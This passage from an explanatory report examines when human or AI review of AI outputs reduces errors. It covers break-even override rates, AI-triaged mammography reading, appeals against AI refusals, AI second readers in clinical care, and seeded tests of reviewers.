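In the third row, 6 percent of the selected outputs are wrong, which is above the break-even point of 3.2 percent. Reviewers correct between three and four errors and make about two correct outputs wrong. If the organisation picked the 100 cases at random, they would contain only about one error, and review would raise the total to about 11. The benefit therefore depends on how well the selection finds errors. A language model's own hedges are a poor guide, but missing documents or disagreement between two models might work better.

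The Swedish breast screening trial used an AI risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. Only mammograms with the top score of 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared rates of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a normal result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, and it met that test. In both groups, 98.5 percent of healthy women were correctly cleared, epocrates reports. A radiologist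 still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports reducing human review for low-risk cases but not eliminating it.

**Appeals.** The fourth row assumes that the AI system refuses 300 applications, 5 of them wrongly. Two of those 5 applicants appeal, as do 30 of the 295 it rightly refused. Reviewers correct one error on average and occasionally grant an appeal they should have rejected. Appeals could work better, because applicants can bring new evidence. But they come after the harm has begun, and nobody appeals against a wrongful approval. A system that could wrongly refuse emergency treatment should not rely on appeals.

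With **AI as second reader**, a person makes the decision and the AI system looks for mistakes. The last row shows the result if the person alone would be wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI system's. When the two disagree, the person accepts 64 percent of correct advice and 35 percent of wrong advice, as the doctors in the dermatology study did. The result is much better than the person alone but worse than the AI system alone, because the person rejects much of the correct advice.

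*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes the AI tool used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, as a safety net that runs in the background when clinicians enter information such as a diagnosis or treatment. In OpenAI and Penda's own study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

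A later randomised trial was less encouraging about patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Those with it wrote better notes and treatment plans, at a cost of about four US cents per patient. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other clinicians' patients. After statistical adjustment, failure appeared less likely with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance.

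A second reader can give sound advice and still have little effect on decisions. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly sound in 92 percent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in 57 percent. The experts judged 72 percent of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

The second reader can also be another AI system instead of a person. Wu and colleagues found that this reduced potential harm when a strong model made the final decision, and that models from different companies did better together than a model reviewing its own work. Some combinations did worse than the best model alone. The break-even condition also applies to an AI reviewer, so an organisation should measure how many correct outputs it makes wrong as well as how many errors it finds.

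**Testing review before relying on it.** If 1 percent of AI outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly override fewer than about 0.6 percent of correct outputs. An organisation can check this before launch by adding outputs known to be correct to its seeded-error test. If reviewers override none of 500 correct outputs, the organisation can be about 95 percent confident that their wrongful override rate is below 0.6 percent, because $0.994^{500} \approx 0.05$. If they override 10, their rate is probably around 2 percent, and the organisation should not present their review as a way of reducing errors unless the errors they catch are much more harmful than those they introduce.
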